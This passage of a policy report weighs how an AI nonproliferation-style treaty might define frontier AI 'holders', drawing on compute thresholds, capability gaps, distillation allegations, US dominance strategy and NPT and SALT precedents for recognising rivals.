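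The NPT uses a cut-off date for a first nuclear explosion, but AI has no equivalent event. The event could be the release of a model as good as the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which scores about 126 on Epoch's index. The United States would then probably be the only country to qualify if the cut-off were the start of 2024. With a cut-off at the start of 2026, China would qualify easily, since several of its models score about 145. France would also qualify, because in May 2025 the Paris company Mistral released a model that scores about 135.

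A capability test could instead admit any country whose best model trails the world's best by no more than a set number of months. China would qualify under a twelve-month limit on all the recent estimates. Under a six-month limit, it would fail on CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4, fall right at the limit with GLM-5.2, and pass on Lambert's estimate for Kimi K3. The twelve-month limit would also admit other countries. Mistral's 2025 model came out about eight months after the first American model with a higher score, so France would have qualified that spring.

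Someone would also have to run the tests. In a Just Security critique, a former State Department official called American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". According to the same article, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government. China would be very unlikely to accept an American office as the judge of its status. If the test were repeated every year, China could also lose that status after one bad year, a risk no nuclear-weapon state has faced.

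The remaining option is a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Lawmakers already use such thresholds to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act set one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 set one at 10²⁶. A treaty could define a holder as a state in which someone has trained a model above the threshold.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

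6 × (active parameters) × (training tokens),

where the active parameters are the adjustable numbers that the model uses at each step, and tokens are the word fragments that it learns from. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch's estimate is almost the same. Its estimates for six well-known models, against both thresholds, are:

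| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
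| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

On these figures, China meets a threshold of 10²⁵, but only through Qwen3-Max, whose estimate Epoch labels "speculative". China does not meet a threshold of 10²⁶. The United States does, but only through Elon Musk's xAI, since the estimate for GPT-5 is below 10²⁶.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, many more than its predecessors. If it uses about 3.2 percent of them (90 billion) for each token, the same share as Kimi K2, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, then its training took 6 × (9 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These assumptions are only illustrative, but any similar ones would put Kimi K3 above the lower threshold and far below the higher one.

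China could probably pass the higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, if its status depended on it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. If each delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is typical for an H100 in training, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Huawei's chips may do worse in practice than their ratings suggest, but even at half the speed the run would take less than three months. A treaty that set the line at 10²⁶ and a deadline a year away would therefore encourage a training run of that size, whether or not anyone needed the model.

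The deeper weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is only loosely related to ability. Kimi K2 Thinking used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute but scores about 19 points higher on Epoch's index, because methods improved between 2023 and 2025. Grok 4 used more than seven times the compute estimated for GPT-5 but scores slightly lower. A fixed threshold would gradually stop marking the frontier, and countries that stayed below it could still have very capable models.

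| Criterion | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| List naming the two | Admitted | Admitted | None |
| GPT-4-level model before 2024 | Admitted | Probably excluded | Probably none |
| GPT-4-level model before 2026 | Admitted | Admitted | France |
| Within 12 months of the best model | Admitted | Admitted | Perhaps France |
| Within 6 months of the best model | Admitted | Depends on the measure | Probably none |
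| 10²⁵ FLOP training run | Admitted | Admitted, on uncertain estimates | Perhaps France |
| 10²⁶ FLOP training run | Admitted | Excluded on 2025 estimates | Probably none |

Only a list of names reliably produces exactly two holders. Criteria that China meets comfortably tend to admit another country as well, and criteria strict enough to exclude every other country leave China on the edge or outside. Negotiators could agree privately on the two countries and then look for a number that fits. The NPT's cut-off date similarly fitted the five countries that already had the bomb.

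### Companies own the models

All of these definitions apply to states, but the American frontier models belong to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, not to the US government. The computers that run them are also mostly privately owned. Five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The NPT's nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over their own weapons, whereas the United States, as an AI holder, would be promising that its companies won't sell, publish or lose their products.

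The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for what their private companies do in space and requires them to authorize and supervise it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to let international inspectors into private chemical plants. An AI agreement could similarly define a holder as a state that allows frontier development on its territory and takes responsibility for it. The United States would then need the legal power to license training runs and stop them.

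China's frontier developers are companies too, and there are more of them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, but a promise not to pass on frontier AI would require Chinese developers to give up more, because many of them publish their models for anyone to download. CAISI got a copy of GLM-5.2 that way, and the government of any country that was supposed to forgo the technology could do the same.

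It can also be unclear which state a model belongs to. Epoch's records list the Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom because Google DeepMind is based in London and has an American parent company. If a treaty assigned models by the developer's location, Britain might be a holder. If it assigned them by the location of the computers, a Chinese model trained on rented chips in Malaysia could count towards Malaysia. Using the parent company's home country avoids both results and suits the United States and China better than any other rule.

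### Distillation and theft

Some Americans object that China has not earned its position because its companies copied American models. The main allegation is distillation, in which a developer sends an existing model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. American companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of service forbid others from doing so. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire said that all three leading American laboratories and the White House had accused China of distillation on a massive scale. He argued that distillation lets a company skip much of the training process at almost no cost.

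The most specific evidence came from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't check those numbers without Anthropic's records. McGuire also pointed out that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude when asked, but this is weaker evidence, because a model could pick up the name from the large amount of Claude-written text on the internet. In CAISI's results, Chinese models did well on public tests and poorly on private ones. Distillation might produce this pattern, but so might ordinary tuning to the tests.

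Allegations of outright theft go further and are usually less specific. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June 2026 that China had run a campaign to steal American technology through hacking, spies, academic collaboration and investment (Magnier, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, 2026). His testimony covered decades of espionage across many industries and doesn't establish that any particular Chinese model contains stolen code. Another witness at the hearing, John Yang of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, replied by asking for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". In November two House committee chairmen published the results of an investigation that included possible distillation (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

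DeepSeek has answered the charge for one of its models, R1. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in 2025, the company said it had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's answers. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained text from OpenAI's models, and that R1's base model might have learned from that text indirectly. The reply does not address DeepSeek's later models or Anthropic's accusation about accounts.

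Distillation probably helped Chinese companies, though nobody outside them can say how much. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's abilities into a homegrown part, from its own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. No benchmark can separate the two, so a treaty could not sensibly admit China based on its homegrown abilities alone.

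Nuclear history suggests that a country's legal status needn't depend on where its technology came from. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had passed to Moscow. The Soviet Union still qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, because the only test was whether a country had exploded a device before the treaty's cutoff date. Similarly, a country that can build frontier models is equally able to misuse or sell them, however it learned to build them.

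The origin of China's abilities does matter for the terms of a deal. If Chinese companies depend on learning from American models, they can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake, and American companies could widen the gap by blocking their access. A joint slowdown would help Chinese companies catch up, because they could keep learning from American models while those models improved more slowly. Washington would therefore have good reason to demand a ban on unauthorized distillation, and some way of detecting it, before accepting any cap on American training.

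## Whether a strategy of AI dominance rules out an equal

American strategy documents mostly call for the United States to stay ahead of China and for other countries to build on American technology and follow American standards. A president could pursue both aims and still give China the same legal rights as the United States, although some agreements would fit those aims much better than others. The case against treaty status for China begins with the claim that American strategy rules out an equal, but only a few sentences in the documents do so.

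### The aim before 2025

Trump uses the word "dominance," and his officials were already using it in his first term. In a 2020 press statement on its strategy for emerging technologies, the White House called "American dominance in science and technology" more important than ever and accused China and Russia of stealing technology.

Biden's officials mostly avoided the word "dominance" but adopted a more demanding policy. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, and that in advanced chips it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the best AI chips and many tools for making them.

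Sullivan's change of reasoning matters for recognition because it gives Washington a reason to hold China back even when America is comfortably ahead. If the United States only needs to be two generations ahead, China can advance as long as America advances at the same rate, but if it needs the largest possible lead, any Chinese progress is a loss.

In October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that set the objective of leading the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI. It also directed agencies to protect American laboratories from foreign spies and to work on international rules. Sullivan said when he presented it that the United States should always be willing to talk to China about the risks. That year, the United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly. Biden therefore treated China both as a competitor to slow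 down and as a country to consult about dangers, which amounts to practical recognition.

Trump has kept the chip controls and dropped most of the multilateral diplomacy. His chip policy is looser than Biden's in one respect, because he lets Nvidia sell China its second-tier H200 under licence. This resembles the approach Sullivan abandoned, of letting the country that is behind have older technology. Bessent said in a November interview, reported by AsiaOne, that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips. He also played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. If two cabinet members can both support dominance and still disagree about how much to sell China, the goal of dominance evidently leaves much of the policy undecided.

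### Trump's order and the AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (White House, *Executive Order 14179*, 2025, section 2). The order does not define dominance or mention China.

The verb "sustain" indicates that Trump believed the United States already had dominance, at a time when Chinese developers were only months behind. DeepSeek had released its R1 model three days before he signed. So dominance, as Trump used it there, must be something a country can have while a rival is close behind, and can't mean that no other country has frontier AI.

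A later president could also revoke the order with a signature, as Trump had just done with Biden's main order on AI. The order directs government agencies and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

Section 4 of the order called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its language is the strongest in any of the documents. On the opening page, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". If US dominance is unchallenged, no other country is its equal, and arguably none is a serious rival. The introduction, signed by officials Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

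Their explanation of why the race matters is more modest. Whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem", they wrote, will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. This makes dominance largely a matter of market share, and the chapter on international diplomacy follows the same idea. Its main proposals are:

- to export complete packages of American chips, models, applications and standards to any country willing to join an American "AI alliance";
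- to counter Chinese influence in bodies that make rules and standards, such as the UN and the International Telecommunication Union;
- to tighten chip controls, for example by using location checks on advanced chips and by restricting components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves;
- to press allies into matching American controls, with tariffs and extraterritorial export rules against those that sell China what American companies may not.

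The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, which compares the American and Chinese plans, describes the American goal as technological primacy, partly through making other countries dependent on American products. It adds that the American plan treats partners mostly as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line.

The Action Plan treats China as an adversary to be denied the best chips and kept from writing the rules. It criticizes Chinese companies for trying to shape international bodies' standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A government with that complaint would find it hard to share control of an AI inspectorate with Beijing.

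In a passage on testing, however, the White House wrote that the risks in American frontier models are probably a "preview" of what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future. Its officials therefore expected adversaries to reach the current American level soon despite the controls, and their strategy was to stay ahead as those adversaries advanced.

The plan also compares AI to the space race, which "we won". The comparison leaves more room for an equal than may have been intended. In 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union joined the Outer Space Treaty, which binds both to the same rules, including a ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union kept its space programme after losing the race to the Moon. American officials at the time saw no contradiction between trying to win and accepting equal legal terms. But the treaty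 left each country free to build better rockets, and an agreement to cap AI training would take away the equivalent freedom.

### The National Security Strategy and its successor

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (December 2025) is milder in tone. It criticizes earlier American leaders for seeking permanent world domination and says the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself". Scott Anderson of Brookings noted that the strategy drops the explicit focus on competition between major powers that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration shared.

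The text doesn't support reading this as giving up AI dominance, because the "domination" it rejects is political control of other countries' affairs. The document also calls for American dominance in energy and finance, and for the United States to have the most advanced technology in the world. Its list of the country's "core, vital" interests includes ensuring that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward".

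The strategy states that the economic relationship with China began in 1979 as one between a rich country and a very poor one, and is now one between "near-peers". No other document discussed here comes as close to openly recognising China's general standing. But the phrase covers only economics, and the "near" was presumably deliberate. The same chapter calls for trade with China to concentrate on non-sensitive goods and for a military balance that favours the United States and its allies.

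Two other passages would make a treaty harder. In one, the White House opposed "sovereignty-sapping incursions" by transnational organizations, and an international agency with a right to inspect American data centres would be an obvious example. In the other, it wrote that no adversary should be able to "hold America at risk", and promised a missile shield, the Golden Dome. That aim is hard to reconcile with mutual vulnerability, where each of two nuclear powers can devastate the other even after being struck first. An official who rejects mutual vulnerability in nuclear weapons will probably not accept it in AI.

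According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary, the strategy is as likely to be forgotten as to prove foundational, partly because it was written with so little consultation within the administration. The commentary also suggested that a crisis over Taiwan could put great-power competition back at the centre of policy. If that happened, the "near-peers" language might disappear well before anyone negotiated a treaty.

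In August 2026 the White House released a less noticed document, the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), on how research should support the security strategy. It calls for "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, but only for "competitive advantage" in military and other national security uses of AI. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (2026) pointed out the difference in wording.

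The weaker wording may reflect how fast AI changes, since the same sentence calls the field "rapidly evolving". It may also be an admission that clear superiority is out of reach when the rival is a few months behind. Either way, a country can have an advantage over a strong competitor. But the strategy sets a higher aim for artificial general intelligence, which it lists among the technologies that could upset the strategic balance. It holds that the United States must lead in this area so that a breakthrough abroad does not take it by surprise.

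The same document leaves room for arms control. The White House wrote that "cooperative mutual restraint" can, in some areas, deny rivals an advantage and save American resources for higher priorities. Its examples are the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons and the one that keeps weapons of mass destruction out of space. The White House didn't propose restraint in AI, but it told agencies to keep assessing where restraint in emerging technologies would serve American interests, and its list of those technologies includes AI. The treaties it cited bind China and the United States equally. Every party gives something up, and none gets a recognized right to keep what the others renounce.

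### Trump at the United Nations

Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 sounds like a flat refusal. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, and said that whoever masters the technology first wins. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that he promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice and to keep leading "safely and responsibly".

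Two days later he received Xi at the White House and spoke of their "common interests". That same day he had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. The two governments then announced their AI dialogue.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Trump objected to a global body with power over American companies, and a dialogue between two governments has no such power. Much of his objection also would not apply to a bilateral document giving both countries the same duties. It would apply to a nonproliferation-style treaty, which needs most countries to join and someone to inspect them, and so would closely resemble the scheme he described. On this evidence, Trump is a bigger obstacle to treaty status than to agreed equality, and his dislike of the treaty would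 have little to do with China.

### Three meanings of dominance

The documents use "dominance" for at least three aims, which conflict with different kinds of recognition.

| Meaning of dominance | Practical recognition | Declared recognition | Agreed equality | Treaty status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lead | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible, unless it caps training | Compatible, unless it caps training |
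| Setting standards and winning markets | Compatible | Compatible | Conflict if the two write rules jointly | Conflict |
| Having no equal | Compatible | Compatible if officials still rank China second | Conflict | Conflict |

The United States could have the same duties as China to report accidents or admit inspectors without losing its lead in capability. A cap on training is different because the leading country would reach it first. The United States would still have more computing power, but officials who want it to stay ahead would expect its lead in capability to shrink.

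The American goal of controlling standards and markets conflicts mainly with China having an equal say. If the two countries jointly ran an agency that decided which models were safe, American officials could no longer "roll out" their own rules to the world, as Bessent hoped to. A treaty modeled on the NPT would also weaken American control of markets. States that gave up frontier AI would expect the holders to supply them with its benefits, and China, as a holder, would have as much right to supply them as the United States, whereas the Action Plan's purpose in exporting American AI is to stop countries from turning to Chinese suppliers.

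A strategy of having no equal rules out agreeing to equality with China or giving it equal status in a treaty, whatever the terms. It still allows talks with China and even praise, such as Bessent's in May, when he still ranked China second.

Trump's phrase about unchallenged dominance therefore rules out an equal, but the policies his officials have built on it mostly do not. Those policies aim to keep a lead and win markets, and the goal in the most recent strategy document is only an advantage. A president who wanted an agreement could find plenty of support in these texts for describing it as a way to protect the American lead.

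### The case for keeping the aim

Bessent makes the simplest argument, that the American lead is the best defence against Chinese models. According to AsiaOne, he said those models were already being used in cyberattacks. The reasoning is that a model that can break into a system can also find the weakness first. If American models can find a flaw four months before Chinese ones can, American companies have four months to repair it. The July 2026 tests of Kimi K3 suggest that American models do lead in hacking.

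One objection is that finding flaws early helps only those who repair them, and hospitals and water companies can take far longer than four months to do so. Another is that armed forces take years to turn a new model into an advantage on the battlefield, which is why The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls the current American lead "effectively meaningless" militarily. It also quotes Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec, who warns that China has models it doesn't release, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public tests suggest.

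Bessent's supporters can answer that software companies adopt new models much faster than armies do, and that a short lead is better than none. That seems right for cyber defence. But Chinese officials could make the same argument for a Chinese lead, and the two countries can't both be ahead. If every country acted on this argument, they would end up in a race. The argument also gives no reason to refuse China legal rights.

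A stronger worry is that an agreement would hold back the leader while the follower cheated. A secret training run at an American company would probably leak, because journalists, courts and the company's own employees are watching, but one at a Chinese company might not. The White House offered the Biological Weapons Convention as one of its models of restraint, yet the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, after the United States had shut down its own. In its strategy, the White House accordingly promises "persistent readiness" in case adversaries abandon an agreement.

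How easily China could cheat depends on the limit. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is below the estimate for every model in the earlier table of training compute. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each H100 chip, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would pass the limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. A cluster of that size draws roughly as much power as a large office building. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660 times as many. Inspectors would have to find most of those chips before the limit meant much.

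The usual reply to the worry about cheating is that China would have to overtake the United States in secret, not merely exceed a cap. That would require a cluster comparable to the largest American ones, and satellites can detect the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that such a cluster needs. Washington could also insist on counting China's chips before it accepted any cap, and could resume training with several times China's computing power if it caught a violation. This reply is fairly convincing for a high cap but less so for a low one, especially as better methods let developers do more with each chip. The worry about cheating is therefore a good reason to reject a strict cap without inspection, but not to reject equal duties to report accidents, since a country would gain very little by violating them.

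The last argument for keeping the aim is moral. China's government uses AI to watch and censor its own population, and the United States would seem to approve of this if it signed a treaty naming China a lawful holder of frontier AI. Under a nonproliferation-style agreement, the United States would also help deny frontier AI to democracies such as Japan while accepting it in an authoritarian state.

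Defenders of recognition can point out that the NPT did not require anyone to approve of the Soviet government. They can also quote Trump's own strategy, in which the White House wrote that there is nothing hypocritical about good relations with countries whose systems of government differ from America's, and that it would not impose democratic change on them. An administration with that policy can hardly refuse an agreement on the grounds that China isn't democratic, though Congress might.

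The nuclear comparison is weaker here, because a nuclear weapon is of little use for governing a country, whereas a government could use frontier AI to read every citizen's messages. A treaty right to hold the technology would in practice be a right to use it at home, unless the treaty also restricted domestic uses. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept such restrictions or let foreigners check compliance. The moral objection is therefore more serious for AI than it was for the bomb. It applies most strongly to treaty status, which creates a right, and hardly at all to an incident channel.

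### Amodei's argument for pacing

Dario Amodei accepts much of the case for a lead over China and wants to use part of that lead to improve safety. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the Chinese Communist Party as the actor most likely to build an AI-enabled totalitarian state and opposed selling it chips or chipmaking machines. He argued that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer to build powerful AI more carefully.

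In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he announced a precautionary slowdown but still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", as ABC News reported. Sam Altman, who also slowed his company's work that month, put less weight on the rivalry, writing that no amount of "American competitive pressure" should justify recklessness.

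In Amodei's writing, China is both the rival that limits how far American companies can slow down and the partner without which stricter regulation would not work. He would grant it practical recognition and probably matching duties on narrow subjects, such as keeping AI from being used for biological weapons. Equal standing at the frontier would conflict with his plan, which relies on China being behind.

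Using a lead to be cautious shrinks it. If American developers are six months ahead and pause for three, they have at most three months left. Amodei proposes to widen the lead with tighter chip controls, but these also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate, and his longer-term plan needs their cooperation. He may be right that controls give Washington something to trade, but that helps only if Washington is prepared to trade them at some point, which Sullivan's principle of the largest possible lead would rule out.

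### The case for giving it up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, rejects the race entirely. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argue that nobody knows how to control such a system and that countries racing each other will not stop to find out. In their view, an uncontrolled system would kill Americans and Chinese alike, so the dominance a country sought by building it first would be worthless.

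The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and prohibit some kinds of AI research. Owners of any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to move it to a monitored site. The limit is this low so that clusters below it could not do much harm; 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

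The draft makes China a co-founder with the same duties as the United States. Yet neither country would be a holder in this report's sense, because both would stop training frontier models. The draft is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the NPT. This approach avoids the awkwardness of granting China a right that Japan lacks, but it would require a larger sacrifice from the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry and therefore the most to stop.

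The argument depends on its first step, which Trump does not accept. Many AI researchers also think the danger is smaller or more manageable than MIRI does. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand will not shut down a vast industry to avoid it. MIRI's researchers reply that the chance is far higher, and that a country doesn't need to be certain of a disaster to insure against one. They also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. If an accident created that will, the conflict with dominance would matter much less, because few people would still want to win the race.

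*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, reaches a related conclusion without assuming that anyone will lose control. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten every other state's survival, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it roughly describes the great powers' current situation.

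If they are right, the United States cannot have unchallenged dominance, because China can prevent it. But the United States can still compete, and they want it to, by building more chip factories at home and controlling more tightly where advanced chips go. They also see a shared interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. In their strategy, China is a power whose threats Washington must take seriously. This is a kind of equality, but it rests on the ability to do harm and requires no formal agreement. Practical recognition would be enough for the two sides to discuss which projects each would find intolerable.

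The weak point is detection. Satellites can see missile silos, but a government would have to judge from outside whether a rival's training run was about to produce something decisive, and even the developers may not know. A government that misjudged could attack too late, or start a war over an ordinary product. The paper argues that spies and cyberattacks already reach deep into AI companies, and that the two sides could reduce the danger by making their red lines clear. An incident channel of the kind agreed in September 2026 would help them communicate those red lines, but it would not reveal what either side was hiding.

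The most practical argument for recognition is that it would only acknowledge what is already true. China trains frontier models, some of them a few months behind the best American ones. Withholding recognition does not slow Chinese laboratories, and the United States might be able to offer it in exchange for concessions such as inspections or a promise not to publish dangerous models.

This argument is close to decisive for declared recognition. China is a leading AI power, so the United States would give up little by agreeing to say so. The argument is weaker for kinds of recognition that confer rights. China's models may now lag by up to nine months, and American officials hope that chip controls will widen the gap. A treaty would let China keep its current status even if it fell behind, as Britain has kept its place among the nuclear powers. Opponents can fairly say that this concedes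 something new. Supporters would have to show that China's concessions were worth more than the chance of leaving it behind, which depends on whether the controls work. After four years of controls, Chinese developers were still only months behind.

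## How Washington has dealt with rivals' claims to equal standing since 1968

American governments have often wanted superiority over a rival and still signed agreements that treated it as an equal. They did so for China in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and for the Soviet Union in the 1972 Moscow agreements. Since 2009 they have been much more guarded with China, and have declined even to acknowledge that each country could devastate the other with nuclear weapons. On this record, Washington concedes equal standing when it can no longer stop the rival and gets something in return, and it prefers wording that lets it deny having conceded anything.

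### A treaty that admitted China without naming it

A month before China's first atomic test in October 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers discussed attacking Chinese nuclear sites and decided against an unprovoked strike. The United States had no diplomatic relations with Beijing and regarded the Nationalist government on Taiwan as the government of all China. Yet in July 1968 Johnson's government signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Beijing qualified for the top category, nuclear-weapon state.

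The treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 made this fairly easy, because it covered China without any American official having to sign a text that named it. China had exploded five devices by then, the last only days earlier. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, traced the definition to the draft treaty of 24 August 1967, in a history available in English from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2017). The negotiators worried that a country might build a bomb after the treaty came into force and so gain the privileges of a nuclear-weapon state. They were presumably thinking of countries such as India, and China's inclusion was a by-product.

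The two superpowers submitted the August draft as separate, identical papers because, Timerbaev wrote, Moscow was not politically ready to call an unfinished text "Soviet-American". In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments similarly published separate lists of nearly identical AI commitments.

Signing the treaty raised another problem of recognition. Some governments, such as East Germany's, had no diplomatic relations with at least one of the treaty's sponsors. At Moscow's suggestion, the negotiators let governments join through Washington, London or Moscow. Beijing could therefore have joined through London or Moscow without dealing with the United States. Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured Johnson that joining would "in no way imply recognition or change in status of regimes" that Washington did not recognize, according to the official history by the U.S. Arms Control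 and Disarmament Agency (2025).

Taipei signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the first day, as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Washington then recognized Taipei as the government of China, so on paper China had promised to forgo nuclear weapons, even though Beijing had already tested a hydrogen bomb.

Five Senate opponents of the treaty signed a minority report in September 1968. According to the agency's history, they objected that inspectors might fail to catch cheating, that the treaty might damage relations with Europe's atomic energy community, and that the costs were uncertain. They also asked whether this was a time to "take Soviet promises on faith", since Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The history does not list China's rank among their objections.

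The Foreign Relations Committee approved the Nonproliferation Treaty by 13 votes to 3, but Congress adjourned before the full Senate voted. Richard Nixon, then running for president, had asked for a delay because of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. Three months after winning the election, he asked for the Senate's consent himself, though he said in his *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification* (1969) that he still condemned the invasion. According to Time's *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, he wanted to ease the way for arms talks with Moscow.

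In the final debate, Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut proposed that the treaty lapse if one of its nuclear-weapon states attacked another country's independence. Majority Leader Mike Mansfield opposed him. According to the Congressional Record (1969), Mansfield listed the countries with atomic weapons as the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, "this country, and China". He added that he did not know what kind France had, and that Chinese weapons could not be compared with American or Soviet ones. He evidently saw no difficulty in acknowledging China's bomb while the United States recognized a different Chinese government.

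The Senate consented to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 13 March 1969 by 83 votes to 15, 17 more than the 66 it needed (Voteview, *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 16*, 1969). Senators seemed more anxious about new duties than about any country's status. A proposal by Sam Ervin of North Carolina, stating that the United States took on no obligation to defend non-nuclear countries, won 25 votes (Voteview, 1969). Nixon shared the concern. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*, Kissinger (1969) relayed Nixon's instruction that officials publicly deny that the treaty created any new commitments abroad.

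The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty was easy for the United States to accept because it required little of the country. American law already forbade giving nuclear weapons to other countries, and the treaty set no numerical limit on the American arsenal. The Senate had also endorsed the general aim, 84 to 0, in May 1966, as Voteview's *89th Congress > Senate > Vote 300* (1966) records. China didn't want the status the treaty offered. Its government called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

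So in the closest precedent for treaty status, the rival had not asked for that status or helped draft the terms. The United States got the other countries' promises whether or not China joined. AI negotiators who copied the cut-off date would have to agree on the date with China.

### SALT I: how unequal numbers became parity

Parity with the Soviet Union was harder to accept, because it meant limits on American weapons. In the early 1960s the United States had far more intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union. It stopped adding land-based launchers in 1967, and the Soviets overtook it within a few years. Soon after taking office in 1969, Nixon said he preferred the word "sufficiency" to "superiority". By then, regaining a large lead would have required an expensive build-up that the Soviets could probably have matched.

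The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened that November. In Moscow on 26 May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two small missile-defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Neither country could defend most of its territory, so each accepted being vulnerable to the other's missiles. The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years.

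The two sides had identical limits on missile defences but different limits on offensive weapons. The figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, except for the totals, which are sums.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total launchers at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |
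| Maximum submarine launch tubes | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

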